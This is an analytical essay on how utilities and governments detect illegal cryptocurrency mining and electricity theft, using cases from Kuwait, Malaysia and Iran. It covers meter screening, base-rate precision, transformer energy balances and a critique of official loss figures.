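The electricity ministry said that Al-Wafrah's consumption fell by 55% after the raids. Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) reports that the load on the area's main transformer stations fell from 85 to 36 megawatts, a drop of 49 megawatts or 58%. The ministry expected to save 15 million dinars a year in production costs. Over a year, 49 megawatts comes to 429 GWh, so the expected saving was about 11 US cents per kWh, sixteen times the household price.

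Such a large fall is strong evidence that mining had been using much of the area's electricity. The weather was getting hotter, which should have raised consumption, and nothing else is known to have stopped that week. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no other district as a control. The two load figures also lack times of day, which matters because electricity use varies a lot over a day.

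The fall doesn't show how accurate the list of homes was. If all 100 had used 134 kW, they would have accounted for only 13.4 megawatts. To explain the whole fall, each would have had to use 490 kW, as much as 140 S21s. The ministry also cut off air conditioning and lights when it disconnected mining properties, but the ordinary use of 100 homes at 5,000 kWh a month is only 0.7 megawatts. Either some of the mines were much larger than 134 kW, or miners in homes that weren't on the list switched off when the raids began. In the second case, the screening had missed a large share of the mining. Officials also haven't said how many of the listed homes contained no miners, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate.

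The raids also cast doubt on the world map of mining. Reuters cites a Cambridge estimate that Kuwait had 0.05% of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2022, a share that would have drawn about 5 megawatts. The fall in power use in Al-Wafrah alone was nine times that. Kuwaiti mining may have grown since 2022, or the miners may have hidden their location from their pools.

Miners in Kuwait were easier to find than to convict, because the country had banned trading in cryptocurrency but had no law specifically about mining. Officials argued that mining needed an industrial licence and that no such licence existed. *Court acquits defendants in cryptocurrency mining case* (Al-Hamoud, 2026) reports that a criminal court rejected this argument in February 2026 and acquitted three defendants. The judge held that mining isn't an industrial project, because it turns no raw materials into products, and that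 it is allowed because no law prohibits it.

Three months later, the Court of Appeals took the opposite view in Kuwait's first final ruling on mining. Al-Hamoud (2026), in *‘Crypto’ mining is crime in Kuwait*, reports that the court held that unlicensed mining is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. It fined the convicted defendants 1,000 dinars each, about $3,250, and confiscated their equipment, but cleared them of harming national security.

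Mining continued in Kuwaiti homes throughout. In July 2025 police arrested a man in Sabah Al-Ahmad, another residential area, who had reportedly restarted his operation, according to Arab Times' *Power-Hungry Illegal Crypto Farm Discovered in a Kuwaiti House* (2025). Arab Times' *362 Crypto Mining Devices Seized From Five Homes in Kuwait's Sabah Al-Ahmad* (2026) reports that the authorities took 362 mining devices from five homes there in November 2026. If the devices were S21s, each home drew about 250 kW on average, nearly twice the Al-Wafrah example. At that month's prices, one home's machines would have earned enough to cover the 1,000-dinar fine in about nine days, so losing the machines was probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

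### Two hundred miners among a million meters

Kuwait's electricity ministry searched a district where mining was common. Screening a whole city is harder because very few of the customers a utility tests are mining. Suppose that 200 of a million customers are secretly mining, and that a test flags 95% of miners (its sensitivity) and 0.5% of everyone else. These rates are invented, and much better than Simorgh and colleagues could demonstrate with 58 customers.

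The test finds 190 of the 200 miners. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,800 customers, which is 4,999 people. The share of flagged customers who really are miners, called the precision, is

190 ÷ (190 + 4,999) = 3.7%.

Inspectors would visit about 27 addresses for each miner they found. With a false-alarm rate of 6%, or one mistake among the 17 honest customers in Markazi, they would visit about 310.

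Simorgh and colleagues consider missing a miner worse than falsely flagging a customer. That makes sense when most of the customers tested are miners, but not in this example. Raising the sensitivity from 95% to 100% would find ten more miners, but if it also doubled the false-alarm rate to 1%, it would flag 5,000 more innocent customers.

A second check helps far more. If it confirms 90% of the miners the first test flagged and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms, 171 miners and 100 other customers remain flagged, so the precision rises to 171 ÷ 271, or 63%. However, the two checks together miss 29 of the 200 miners.

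This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If the first test flags a cold store because its load is high and steady, a second test of the same meter readings will probably flag it again. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 2%, the precision would be only 6%. A thermal camera has this weakness too. Nearly all the electricity a building uses turns into heat, so a hot roof only confirms the high power use that the utility already knew about.

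Harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the grid's frequency, are a better candidate. Power supplies like those in mining machines produce them by drawing current in pulses. Dindar and Gül (2021), in *The Detection of Illicit Cryptocurrency Mining Farms in Electrical Distribution Systems*, found a characteristic pattern of harmonics in the neutral wire in field measurements. They suggest that utilities use such measurements to identify high-risk customers, then get legal permission to investigate. A simple electric heater produces almost no harmonics, so this check could rule out many false alarms. It is less likely to rule out an office server room, whose power supplies are similar, and Shakoor warns that other heavy equipment can also resemble miners.

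Searching where miners are common also raises precision. If one meter in 20 served a miner, the first test alone would have a precision of 91%. Kuwait's approach could therefore work well in Al-Wafrah, but a utility that applied it to a whole country could send inspectors to thousands of innocent customers.

### Cannabis farms and other false alarms

Indoor cannabis farms are known to be confused with cryptocurrency mines, because both fill ordinary buildings with equipment that uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat. In 2021 police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit that they believed was a cannabis farm and found a Bitcoin mine instead. In Kuwait, police looking for a mine could find a cannabis farm. Gulf News' *Behind closed doors* reports that police there have found marijuana growing inside a house.

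Hourly readings can often distinguish miners from indoor growers. Growers usually give flowering plants about 12 hours of darkness a day, so the lamps in a single room switch on and off on a timer, and their load factor is about 0.5. A monthly bill shows only total consumption, not this daily pattern. A grower who lights two rooms in turn would have a nearly flat load, like a miner's, so the utility would need other evidence.

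Weather data can help rule out some of the other false alarms. Electric heaters use more power on cold days and irrigation pumps use more in dry spells, while a mining machine's own use hardly changes. A utility could compare each suspect's daily consumption with the temperature, though a miner with air conditioning would also use more in hot weather.

### The privacy of everyone else

A utility has to analyse the electricity readings of a million customers to find 200 miners this way, and those readings can reveal details of the customers' daily lives. *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) lists what researchers believe they can infer from a household's readings, including people's habits, employment status, beliefs, and illnesses or disabilities. *Privacy Preserving Billing in Local Energy Markets with Imperfect Bid-Offer Fulfillment* (2023) gives the example of early-morning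 activity during Ramadan, which can reveal a family's religion. Insurers could use such data to adjust prices, and burglars could use it to plan break-ins.

Supporters of screening can answer that the utility already collects the readings for billing, and that miners on subsidised power impose costs on everyone else. But customers haven't agreed to have those readings used in a criminal investigation, and in the example 96% of those flagged have done nothing wrong. Inspecting a property also intrudes more than analysing its meter readings. The Kuwaiti court that acquitted three defendants in February 2026 warned that stretching existing criminal laws to cover mining would violate the sanctity of homes, although its ruling was about the law on mining, not meter data.

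A utility could intrude less by first checking monthly totals, which reveal much less about daily life, and examining hourly readings only for customers with unusually high totals. This would protect most households' privacy and still catch a home using 100,000 kWh a month. It would miss the workshop that replaced its tools with a mining machine, because the workshop's monthly total stays the same.

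## Finding miners who bypass the meter

Screening customers' meter readings, as in Kuwait, does not reveal a miner who connects machines ahead of the meter. The stolen electricity still flows through the distribution transformer, the last one before the customers. A utility that puts a meter there can compare the electricity it supplied to those customers with the amount it billed them for.

### The transformer's energy balance

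Some of the electricity leaving a transformer never reaches a customer, because it heats the cables on the way. Engineers call this technical loss. Non-technical loss is electricity that someone used but the utility didn't bill. Anas, Javaid and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing Electricity Theft using Smart Meters in AMI*, point out that a utility can only work out its non-technical loss once it knows its technical loss. The calculation is a subtraction:

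unexplained loss = energy through the transformer − sum of customers' meters − technical losses.

Suppose a transformer supplies 300 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a month to 600 customers. Their meters record a total of 240 MWh, and the cables lose 9 MWh as heat. That leaves 51 MWh, or 17% of the supply, unaccounted for. Over the 730 hours of a month, this averages about 70 kW, enough to run 20 S21s continuously.

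The missing electricity may not be going to miners, or even to thieves. Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *EnThM*, divide non-technical losses into theft, lawful use that the utility records wrongly, and errors in estimating unmetered supplies such as street lights. Many electricity thieves don't mine. *Laporan Kes Pendakwaan* (2026), a prosecution report from Malaysia's Energy Commission, describes, without mentioning mining, a company director who pleaded guilty to tampering with his firm's electricity meter and paid a fine of RM60,000 (ringgit).

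Smart meters help narrow down the cause because they typically send a reading every 15 to 30 minutes. If the transformer has the same kind of meter, the utility can do the subtraction for each interval. Twenty mining machines leave a steady gap of about 70 kW, while a workshop that steals only during working hours leaves a gap that closes at night. Inspectors can also use the readings to find when the theft started and compare that with the date a new tenant moved in.

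### The smallest theft it can reveal

*Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023) uses the balance to test for theft. The utility suspects theft if the transformer's reading exceeds the customers' total plus the estimated technical loss by more than an allowance for error in that estimate. In practice, the allowance must also cover other errors. The next table gives assumed sizes for four of them in the example.

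| Source of error | Assumption | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---:|
| Transformer meter | Reads 0.5% too high or too low | 1.5 MWh |
| Customers' meters | All share a bias of 0.5% | 1.2 MWh |
| Technical losses | Estimate is off by a third | 3.0 MWh |
| Customer map | Lists five homes under the wrong transformer | 2.0 MWh |

If these errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.1 MWh. To avoid chasing ordinary errors, a utility might investigate only gaps of at least twice that, or 8.2 MWh. An S21 uses about 2.55 MWh a month, so the utility would detect four machines but not three. The 20 machines in the example would far exceed the threshold, but a single machine in someone's garage would go undetected.

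Random errors in individual meters matter much less than a shared bias. If each of the 600 meters is off by 1% in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by only about 0.1 MWh.

Mistakes in the customer map, the utility's record of which customers each transformer serves, can cause larger errors. If the map leaves out a restaurant that uses 10 MWh a month, that consumption looks like theft by four mining machines. The restaurant is probably listed under a neighbouring transformer, whose balance will be wrong by 10 MWh in the opposite direction, so comparing neighbouring transformers can expose the mistake. Consumption can also seem to be missing because the reading dates differ. If the customers' readings cover one day less than the transformer's, the gap is 8 MWh.

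Theft also increases the technical loss, because the heat in a cable rises with the square of the current. If the utility calculated the 9 MWh from billed consumption alone, it left out the miner's machines, which raise the current by about 20% and the heat by about 45%. The real technical loss is then nearer 13 MWh, and the theft is 47 MWh instead of 51, enough to run 18 machines instead of 20.

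Putting meters higher up the grid would cost less but miss more theft. A substation feeding 20 such transformers supplies 6,000 MWh a month. With the same percentage errors, a theft there would have to reach 164 MWh a month, about what 64 machines use, to be noticeable. Banerjee and colleagues propose checking every level of the grid against the level below it, though they warn that cost limits the use of a rival scheme with double metering.

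### From the street to the building

The balance gives one number for all 600 customers, and any of them could be using the missing 51 MWh. *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* proposes examining each customer's readings once an area fails the test. This can catch an established customer whose recorded consumption suddenly drops, but it is less useful against a miner who rents an empty shop and bypasses the meter from the first day, because there is no earlier consumption to compare against.

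The utility can instead take measurements closer to the customers. *Efficient Power Theft Detection for Residential Consumers* (2019) considers customers who route part or all of their power around the meter. It calculates the balance separately for each line and uses the losses to identify the line with the theft. If four cables leave the transformer and each serves 150 customers, this narrows the search from 600 customers to 150. Technicians can then use a clamp meter, a handheld sensor that closes around a cable and measures the current inside it. If the cable into a house carries 70 kW while the meter registers 0.5 kW, they have found the theft.

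Heat is better evidence when looking for bypassed meters than when looking among metered customers, because a hot roof on a house with a small bill suggests unmetered power. Seventy kilowatts of mining machines give off as much heat as 35 two-kilowatt heaters. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid*, a Bloomberg report, describes drones searching rows of shops and abandoned houses for unexpected heat, while police on the ground carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Bakeries and laundries are hot too, but the utility can rule them out if their bills account for the heat. Some miners install shielding to hide the heat.

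Mining machines have loud fans, so neighbours often notice them. According to The Star, Malaysians have complained about strange bird noises that turned out to be nature recordings covering the sound of machinery. Neighbours may also notice problems with their own electricity. Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining: TNB Lost Nearly RM30 Million In Electricity Theft In Melaka* (2026) reports that a suspected mining house had disrupted the supply to three nearby homes. Inspectors found the house empty and arrested nobody.

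Tenancy records can help identify who set up the machines. In Malaysiakini's *Rumah jadi lombong Bitcoin, pemilik buntu dituntut RM100,000*, a landlord near Kuantan says he met his tenant only once. The tenant claimed to have no bank account and paid the rent on time through a cash deposit machine, so the landlord suspected nothing until the utility demanded that he pay for the stolen electricity. A residents' representative says most of the affected houses are at the corners or ends of rows, close to utility poles. Inspectors can use this to decide where to look first.

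### Malaysia's miners and the price of power

Mining is legal in Malaysia if the miner pays for the power and pays taxes, but few miners could afford the power, unlike in Kuwait. New Straits Times' *Illegal Bitcoin miners steal RM700m in power annually* (2026) reports on a raided house in Kuantan that used 40,703 kWh, with losses of RM21,000 a month. That consumption must be monthly, not daily as the newspaper says, because using that much in a day would take 1.7 megawatts, the draw of nearly 500 S21s. The price works out to RM0.52 per kWh, or about 12 US cents. At that price, an S21 used over $10 of electricity a day in June 2026 and earned about $5.50.

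In November 2025 the energy ministry told parliament that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), had found electricity theft for cryptocurrency mining at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025. The theft caused losses of RM4.57 billion, about US$1.1 billion, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025). TNB was piloting meters on distribution transformers and installing smart meters for customers. It had also built a database of owners and tenants whom it suspected of stealing power for mining. The ministry says inspections are based on this database, according to Daily Express' *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* (2025).

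A record of people is useful because miners move between empty shops and houses, so an address may no longer be useful after a raid. But listing owners puts innocent landlords under suspicion. Fadillah Yusof, the deputy prime minister and energy minister, told parliament that investigators had cleared the owners in 85 cases, according to a press report reproduced by TNB. He advised landlords to make tenants open electricity accounts in their own names, and said TNB now verifies identities with fingerprints and identity cards.

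On 19 November 2025 the government set up a special committee that included the finance ministry, the central bank and TNB. At its first meeting, on 25 November, members debated whether to recommend banning mining altogether. On 27 November, Fadillah gave parliament higher totals. The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025) reports 14,489 premises and RM5.14 billion in losses, but only 77 investigation papers, or one for every 188 premises.

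### How reliable are the loss figures?

No meter recorded the electricity that a miner took through a bypass, so TNB has to estimate it. The natural method is to multiply three numbers:

loss = power the site draws × hours it has been running × price per kWh.

Inspectors can measure the power on the day of the raid, and they know the price. The Kuantan figures suggest that TNB's monthly estimates are sound. A second house there had 10 machines and cost TNB an estimated RM13,700 a month. At the same price, that implies 3.6 kW per machine, almost exactly what an S21 draws.

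The running time is much harder to establish. The Kuantan landlord says TNB first claimed more than RM500,000 from him, then reduced it to RM100,000 after a meeting. He had let the house for about six months. Stealing RM500,000 of electricity in that time would take about 63 S21s, while RM100,000 would take 13, which is much closer to the figures for the other two houses. TNB may have based its original claim on a longer period or many more machines.

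Melaka's figures suggest that officials don't always estimate each case separately. According to Bernama, TNB found 30 mining cases in the state in 2024, with losses of RM10.46 million, and 85 in 2025, with losses of RM29.63 million. The average loss per case differed by less than RM100 between the two years, even though individual losses varied widely. The empty house was costing TNB RM8,000 a month, while a pair of shops raided in January 2026 had cost it an estimated RM1.6 million in total. TNB probably multiplied the number of cases by a standard amount. If so, the reported losses rose only because the number of cases did.

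Other official figures are far lower. The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026) gives losses of RM41 million for 5,133 cases. The Star's *More than RM400mil lost to electricity theft* (2025) puts losses from all electricity theft from 2017 to 2024 at about RM440 million, less than a tenth of the losses the ministry later attributed mostly to mining.

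| What the figure covers | Period | Cases or premises | Loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illegal mining, first total | 2020 to August 2025 | 13,827 | RM4.57 billion | RM330,500 |
| Theft mostly linked to mining, later total | 2020 to 2025 | 14,489 | RM5.14 billion | RM354,800 |
| Mining in Melaka | 2024 | 30 | RM10.46 million | RM348,700 |
| Mining in Melaka | 2025 | 85 | RM29.63 million | RM348,600 |
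| Theft found through smart meters | 2021 to 2025 | 5,133 | RM41 million | RM8,000 |
| Claims for all electricity theft | 2017 to 2024 | 218,852 | RM440 million | RM2,000 |

These figures can't all measure the same thing. The smaller ones may cover only losses that TNB tried to recover from particular customers, and the larger ones may include estimates for sites where it had nobody to bill.

Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, argues in DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) that the billion-dollar figure is probably a lower bound, because it covers only premises that inspectors found. The figure does leave out undetected sites, but it could still be too high if TNB overestimates the loss at each site it finds.

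The Cambridge map provides a rough check on the ministry's total. At RM0.52 per kWh, RM4.57 billion buys about 8.9 TWh, an average of nearly 180 megawatts over the 68 months. The map put Malaysia's share of the world's hashrate at 2.5% in January 2022, which would have drawn about 270 megawatts at the network's average power for that year. The map includes legal mines and has errors, but the comparison at least shows that the total is not impossibly large.

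In May 2026 the deputy energy minister, Abdul Rahman Mohamad, estimated that Malaysia loses RM700 million a year to illegal mining, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). The RM4.57 billion total averages about RM806 million a year. The difference doesn't show that theft fell, because Malaysiakini describes the RM700 million as a yearly average, not a measurement for 2026.

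### More theft or better detection?

The number of theft cases that TNB found with transformer meters and smart meters rose every year from 2021 to 2025, from 379 to 647, 909, 1,298 and 1,900, according to Malay Mail (2026). Fadillah attributed the rise to technology that lets TNB detect cases it would previously have missed. A state official in Melaka took a similar rise there as a sign that illegal mining was becoming more active. Case counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

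TNB could use the energy balance to distinguish better detection from more theft by tracking the unexplained loss at a fixed group of transformers. If cases rose while losses fell, that would point to better detection; if both rose, that would point to more theft. The number of cases per transformer meter would be a poorer guide, because a utility will probably install its first meters where it suspects the most theft. The rate would then fall as the programme expanded, even if theft stayed the same.

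The evidence so far suggests that both explanations are partly true. Bloomberg reported that the authorities had recorded some 3,000 mining-related theft cases in 2025 by early October, when bitcoin was at record highs. That is well above the average of about 2,400 premises a year since 2020. The new meters found 1,900 cases in 2025, so even if all of those involved mining, at least 1,100 mining cases must have been found in other ways, such as through patrols or complaints. Miners also had more reason to steal electricity after the April 2024 halving, which made it harder to profit while paying the normal price.

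In July 2026 the deputy home minister gave parliament the latest totals for raids. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports the arrests, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) counts 75,578 machines and 3,049 raids up to May. That is about 25 machines per raid and one arrest for every five raids. A site with 25 S21s would use about RM33,000 of stolen electricity a month, so it would have to run for ten months to reach the ministry's average loss.

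Some recent sites ran for much less time. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that 71 machines had been running in four rented premises in Johor for about a month before police raided them on 22 and 23 July. If the machines were S21s, they used about RM94,000 of electricity, or RM23,000 per site. Police arrested a manager and two technicians, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). Either the authorities now find some mines much sooner, or the national average is based on too long a typical running time.

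Raids don't necessarily keep miners away from an area. The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026) describes two operations in the town of Seri Iskandar in July. Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar* reports that police seized another 48 machines there on 10 November. If the new machines were on the same transformers, meters left there after the July raids could have shown whether the unexplained loss disappeared and when it returned.

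## How much illegal mining is found: Iran and other campaigns

Malaysia's case counts show how many illegal mines inspectors found, but not how many they missed. To calculate the share they found, an analyst needs a separate estimate of all the mining in a country. Iran is a good place to try this, because its government has cut the country off from the global internet several times since June 2025. A mining machine that can't reach its pool soon runs out of work, so a shutdown should stop most miners at once, and the fall in electricity demand should show how much power they were using.

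### Licences, tariffs and disguises

Iran allows mining with a licence. According to ChainCatcher, the government had issued about 1,000 licences by 2020, but most miners worked without one. Licensed miners can be ordered to disconnect from the grid, an order that unlicensed miners don't receive. CoinGeek's *Iran to cut power supply of legal block reward miners starting July* reports that the grid operator ordered all 118 registered mining centres to disconnect during peak demand.

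Cheap power is the main attraction. Tavanir, the state electricity company, estimates that consumers pay a tenth of what their electricity costs to produce, according to IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). Tavanir also says a kilowatt-hour would sell for about 10 US cents abroad, according to the Iranian news agency ILNA (2026). If production costs about the same, consumers pay around one cent. At that price, even the old S9 in the earlier example could make money.

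Not every customer pays that little. The research centre of Iran's parliament compared mining income with the 2026 electricity tariffs and found that mining is unprofitable at household rates, which rise with consumption, but can be profitable at the rates for farms, businesses, factories and public buildings (summarised by Mehr News Agency, 2026). A miner with a legal grid connection therefore has good reason to pose as a factory or a farm.

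The head of Tehran province's distribution company says most illegal miners in Iran disguise their sites as industrial facilities. MEXC's *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*, a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, also quotes him as saying that some bury their machines or dig tunnels to tap industrial power lines. Hadi Sefidmou, who supervises mining for Tavanir, told the news agency ISNA in an interview printed by the newspaper Kayhan (2026) that over 90% of illegal miners take electricity without authorisation, for example by tampering with the meter or connecting ahead of it.

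A factory is good cover for illegal mining because the utility expects it to use a lot of power. Mehr reports that Tavanir plans to compare the electricity that transformers supply with what the factories and farms connected to them produce. A brickworks that made no bricks would then stand out even if its meter readings looked normal.

### Who finds the machines

Tavanir says it has collected 291,108 illegal machines from 16,118 sites since 2020. That is 18 per site, compared with about 25 per raid in Malaysia. According to ILNA, tips from the public led to 39% of the finds, other organisations to 25%, field inspections to 15% and electricity workers to 13%. The remaining 8% came from data mining and other kinds of inspection. Analysis of electricity data alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the finds, though inspectors may have used meter readings to decide where to go.

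Tavanir pays for tips. In July 2025 the maximum reward was 200 million tomans, about $2,300, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). Kayhan later reported an increase to 300 million tomans and a further 1.5 million for each machine found.

Relying on tips affects which mines inspectors find. Neighbours notice noise, heat and voltage drops, so they are more likely to report 20 machines in a villa than 2,000 on a guarded industrial estate. Alireza Salimi, a member of parliament, says many illegal miners employ armed guards, according to the newspaper Javan. The mines that inspectors miss may therefore be larger on average than the ones they find.

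Seizures also depend on where the police look. They found 21,169 machines in Kerman, more than six times as many as in any other province, but Sefidmou doesn't list Kerman among the provinces with the most mining. He names Khuzestan, Tehran, East Azerbaijan and Khorasan Razavi, and says miners like Khuzestan for its strong grid and Khorasan Razavi because it has fewer blackouts.

### Dividing the megawatts by the machines

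Officials have given many totals for the number of machines and their power. Dividing the total power by the number of machines is a simple way to check these figures.

| What the figure covers | Machines | Power | Power per machine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seized, 2019 to 2021 | 221,163 | 621 MW | 2.8 kW |
| Seized by February 2025 | over 240,000 | 800 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Seized, 2020 to 2026 | 291,108 | 1,018 MW | 3.5 kW |
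| Still running, early 2025 | 700,000 | 2,000 MW | 2.9 kW |
| Running, from MEXC | 427,000 | 1,400 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Offline in the June 2025 shutdown | over 900,000 | 2,400 MW | 2.7 kW |

The figures for 2019 to 2021 come from an earlier report by the parliamentary research centre, which Mehr also summarised. The 700,000 figure comes from Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*.

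All the results look reasonable for modern machines, partly because officials calculated some of the totals from an assumed power per machine. Multiplying 291,108 by 3.5 kW gives 1,018.9 MW, almost exactly the power that Tavanir reported. Between 2021 and February 2025, the number of seized machines rose by about 19,000 and their total power by 179 MW. That would be more than 9 kW for each added machine, nearly as much as three S21s use. Officials probably raised the assumed power for all the machines, including those seized years earlier.

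This matters because Iran's machines may be old. An S9 draws 1.37 kW, so 291,108 of them would use about 400 MW. The estimates of machines still running, 427,000 and 900,000, are also hard to reconcile.

### The June 2025 shutdown

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and from 18 to 25 June the Iranian government shut down almost all access to the global internet. Tavanir said electricity demand fell by 2,400 MW during the outage and attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines going offline.

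However, the shutdown happened in wartime, when workplaces closed and many people left Tehran, which would also have reduced demand. Since 2,400 MW was only about 3.4% of that summer's peak consumption of more than 70,000 MW, closed offices and shops could easily have accounted for much of it.

The timing of the recovery could help separate the two causes. Filterwatch (2025), which monitors Iranian internet censorship, found that traffic on fixed lines was recovering between 20 and 23 June, while the two largest mobile networks stayed mostly offline until the 24th. If mining explained the fall in demand, some of the load should have returned with the fixed lines, before the ceasefire on 24 June let workplaces reopen. Hourly demand data for those days would show whether it did.

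Another check is Iran's Bitcoin hashrate, which the research centre put at 10 EH/s at the end of 2025. If it was similar in June, machines drawing 2,400 MW would have averaged 240 J/TH, about as inefficient as the Antminer S7, which was already outdated in 2017. The count of 900,000 machines is more plausible than the power figure, because it implies an average of 11 TH/s each, slightly less than an S9. But 900,000 S9s would draw about 1,230 MW, only half of the fall in demand.

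Other estimates of Iran's share are much larger. MEXC cites a figure of 4.2% of the world's hashrate, and Infobae's *Bitcoin, afectado por el conflicto en Irán* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg analyst who puts it at 6% to 8%. If Iran's miners draw 2,400 MW, these shares of an 850 EH/s network would bring their average energy per hash down to between 35 and 67 J/TH, which is quite possible. Neither article explains the method behind its figure. The list that MEXC cites also places Kazakhstan ahead of Russia, whereas Luxor's map has Russia second only to the United States. But the 10 EH/s could be too low. Sanctions give Iranian miners a reason to hide their location, and Kuwait's raids suggested that pool data had missed most of the mining there.

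Global hashrate doesn't settle the question either. Bitcoin's difficulty fell by about 7.5% at the end of June 2025, after two weeks of slow blocks. If Iran had 7% of the network and all of it was offline for eight of those 14 days, the shutdown would explain about half of the fall. If Iran had 1%, the effect would be too small to distinguish from chance. American miners switch off in hot weather, so they could have caused most of the fall in either case.

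### Two more shutdowns in 2026

The government cut off the internet again in January 2026, this time in response to protests. The research centre used this shutdown for a more careful test, looking only at demand between 3 and 5 a.m., when most offices and shops are closed anyway. It found that average demand a week into the shutdown was about 930 MW lower than before.

Choosing those hours removes much of the problem with the June figure, but factories also run at night, and weather affects demand at any hour. If miners' 2,000 MW is about 5% of Iran's electricity use, as Tavanir's Mohammad Allahdad says, average demand is around 40,000 MW and the fall was a little over 2% of that. We can't tell from a single week how often night-time demand changes by that much without a shutdown.

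The centre also estimated mining's power use from hashrate. It assumed each machine computes 13 to 15 TH/s and draws 1.3 to 1.5 kW, which is close to an S9. At 100 J/TH, Iran's 10 EH/s would need 1,000 MW. The centre's own result was 1,040 to 1,150 MW at most, and its overall range was 930 to 1,200 MW.

The two methods agree well only because the hashrate method assumes old machines. If Iran's miners used S21s, 10 EH/s would take just 175 MW. Old machines are a sensible assumption where power is stolen, but they don't fit Tavanir's figure of 3.5 kW per seized machine, which is the power of an S21. If Tavanir is right about the machines, the power estimate based on hashrate should be far lower, unless Iran has much more hashrate than the centre thinks.

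Gooya News reposted a commentary that made a larger claim about the same shutdown. It said that demand fell by 1,300 MW and the world's hashrate by 10%, and it blamed farms run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Ten percent of the network was roughly 100 EH/s. Producing that with 1,300 MW would take machines that use 13 J/TH, which is considerably more efficient than an S21, so most of any such fall in hashrate must have happened outside Iran.

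War led to a third and much longer internet shutdown. New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* says it lasted 88 days and ended around early June 2026. The research centre reports that Iran's hashrate fell from 10 EH/s to about 2 EH/s after the war. At 100 J/TH, that would have reduced electricity demand by about 800 MW. The fighting also disrupted the power supply, so the blackout doesn't account for the whole drop.

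Some miners evidently kept working. SBS's *'An old move'* reports that access to the global internet stayed at about 1% of its pre-war level, and anyone with privileged access could have remained connected. Others used satellites. ILNA reports that during the war, inspectors in Tehran found 110 mining machines and a Starlink terminal in a commercial building. The state broadcaster IRIB says the research centre's range leaves out miners on satellite internet. Estimating mining from the drop in power use during a shutdown therefore misses miners who stay connected, but it also counts any drop in other customers' use as mining.

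### The chance of getting caught

The total number of machines seized rose from about 240,000 in February 2025 to 291,108 in 2026, roughly 35,000 a year. The research centre's assumptions imply that around 700,000 machines were running before the war, so inspectors were finding about 5% of them a year. The rate is 8% using MEXC's figure of 427,000 machines and 4% using Tavanir's figure of 900,000.

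The 291,108 machines were seized over six years, whereas the 700,000 still running are a count at one time. Adding the two and concluding that inspectors found 29% of the total would therefore make the rate look much better than it is. Most of the seizures were also early, and the authorities had already found more than 220,000 machines by 2021.

At 5% a year, the risk of losing a machine is unlikely to deter many miners. An S21 on stolen power would have earned about $5.20 a day in November 2026, or $1,900 a year. On 2 December 2026, Iran's parliament approved the first article of a bill that would make illegal miners pay two to four times the value of the energy they used. The Russian news agency Prime (2026) reports that they would also lose their equipment, and repeat offenders could go to prison. An S21 uses about $3,070 of electricity a year at the export price, so the maximum payment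 would be about $12,300. A miner facing a 5% chance of paying it would lose an average of only $610 a year. If the courts use the subsidised price instead, the maximum payment would be about a tenth as large.

Seized machines could also return to use. Of the 291,108, the authorities had destroyed only 91,555. Allahdad, by then the head of Tavanir, asked for the rest to be destroyed quickly and irreversibly.

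Iran had earlier banned all mining in the summer of 2021, and the research centre concluded that more than half of the country's miners ignored the order. Mehr reports that the hashrate fell from 94.6 to 75.3 million TH/s (EH/s), but the first figure would have been over half of the world's network. The digits on either side of the decimal point were probably swapped, so the fall would be from 6.94 to 3.75 EH/s, or 46%. Some of that fall would have come from licensed miners, whose addresses the authorities already had.

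### Who gets the blame for blackouts

Tavanir has a reason to overestimate illegal mining, because blackouts reflect less badly on the electricity company and the government if they are caused by thieves rather than a lack of power stations. The Iranian news site Tabnak blames the power shortage on years of underinvestment, rising consumption and problems with fuel supply, though it agrees that illegal mining worsens it.

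The official estimate has also changed little. Tavanir put mining at 2,000 MW in September 2021, according to Iran International's *Tavanir Company* (2021). It gave almost the same figure in early 2025 and in July 2025, and Sefidmou still said "more than 2,000 MW" in 2026. Over those years the bitcoin price swung widely, miners worldwide replaced most of their machines, and Iran went through two wars. A measured load would hardly have stayed so constant. In February 2025 Tavanir's chief executive suggested that the mining load could be as high as 3,000 MW.

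Estimates of mining's share of the shortage vary just as much. Allahdad said 15% to 20% in July 2025, and Sefidmou later said 20% to 30%. The research centre's figures for the four hottest months are about 6% of the power shortfall and 14% of the energy shortfall. Mining's share of the energy shortfall is larger because mining runs day and night, while the rest of the shortage is worst at peak hours.

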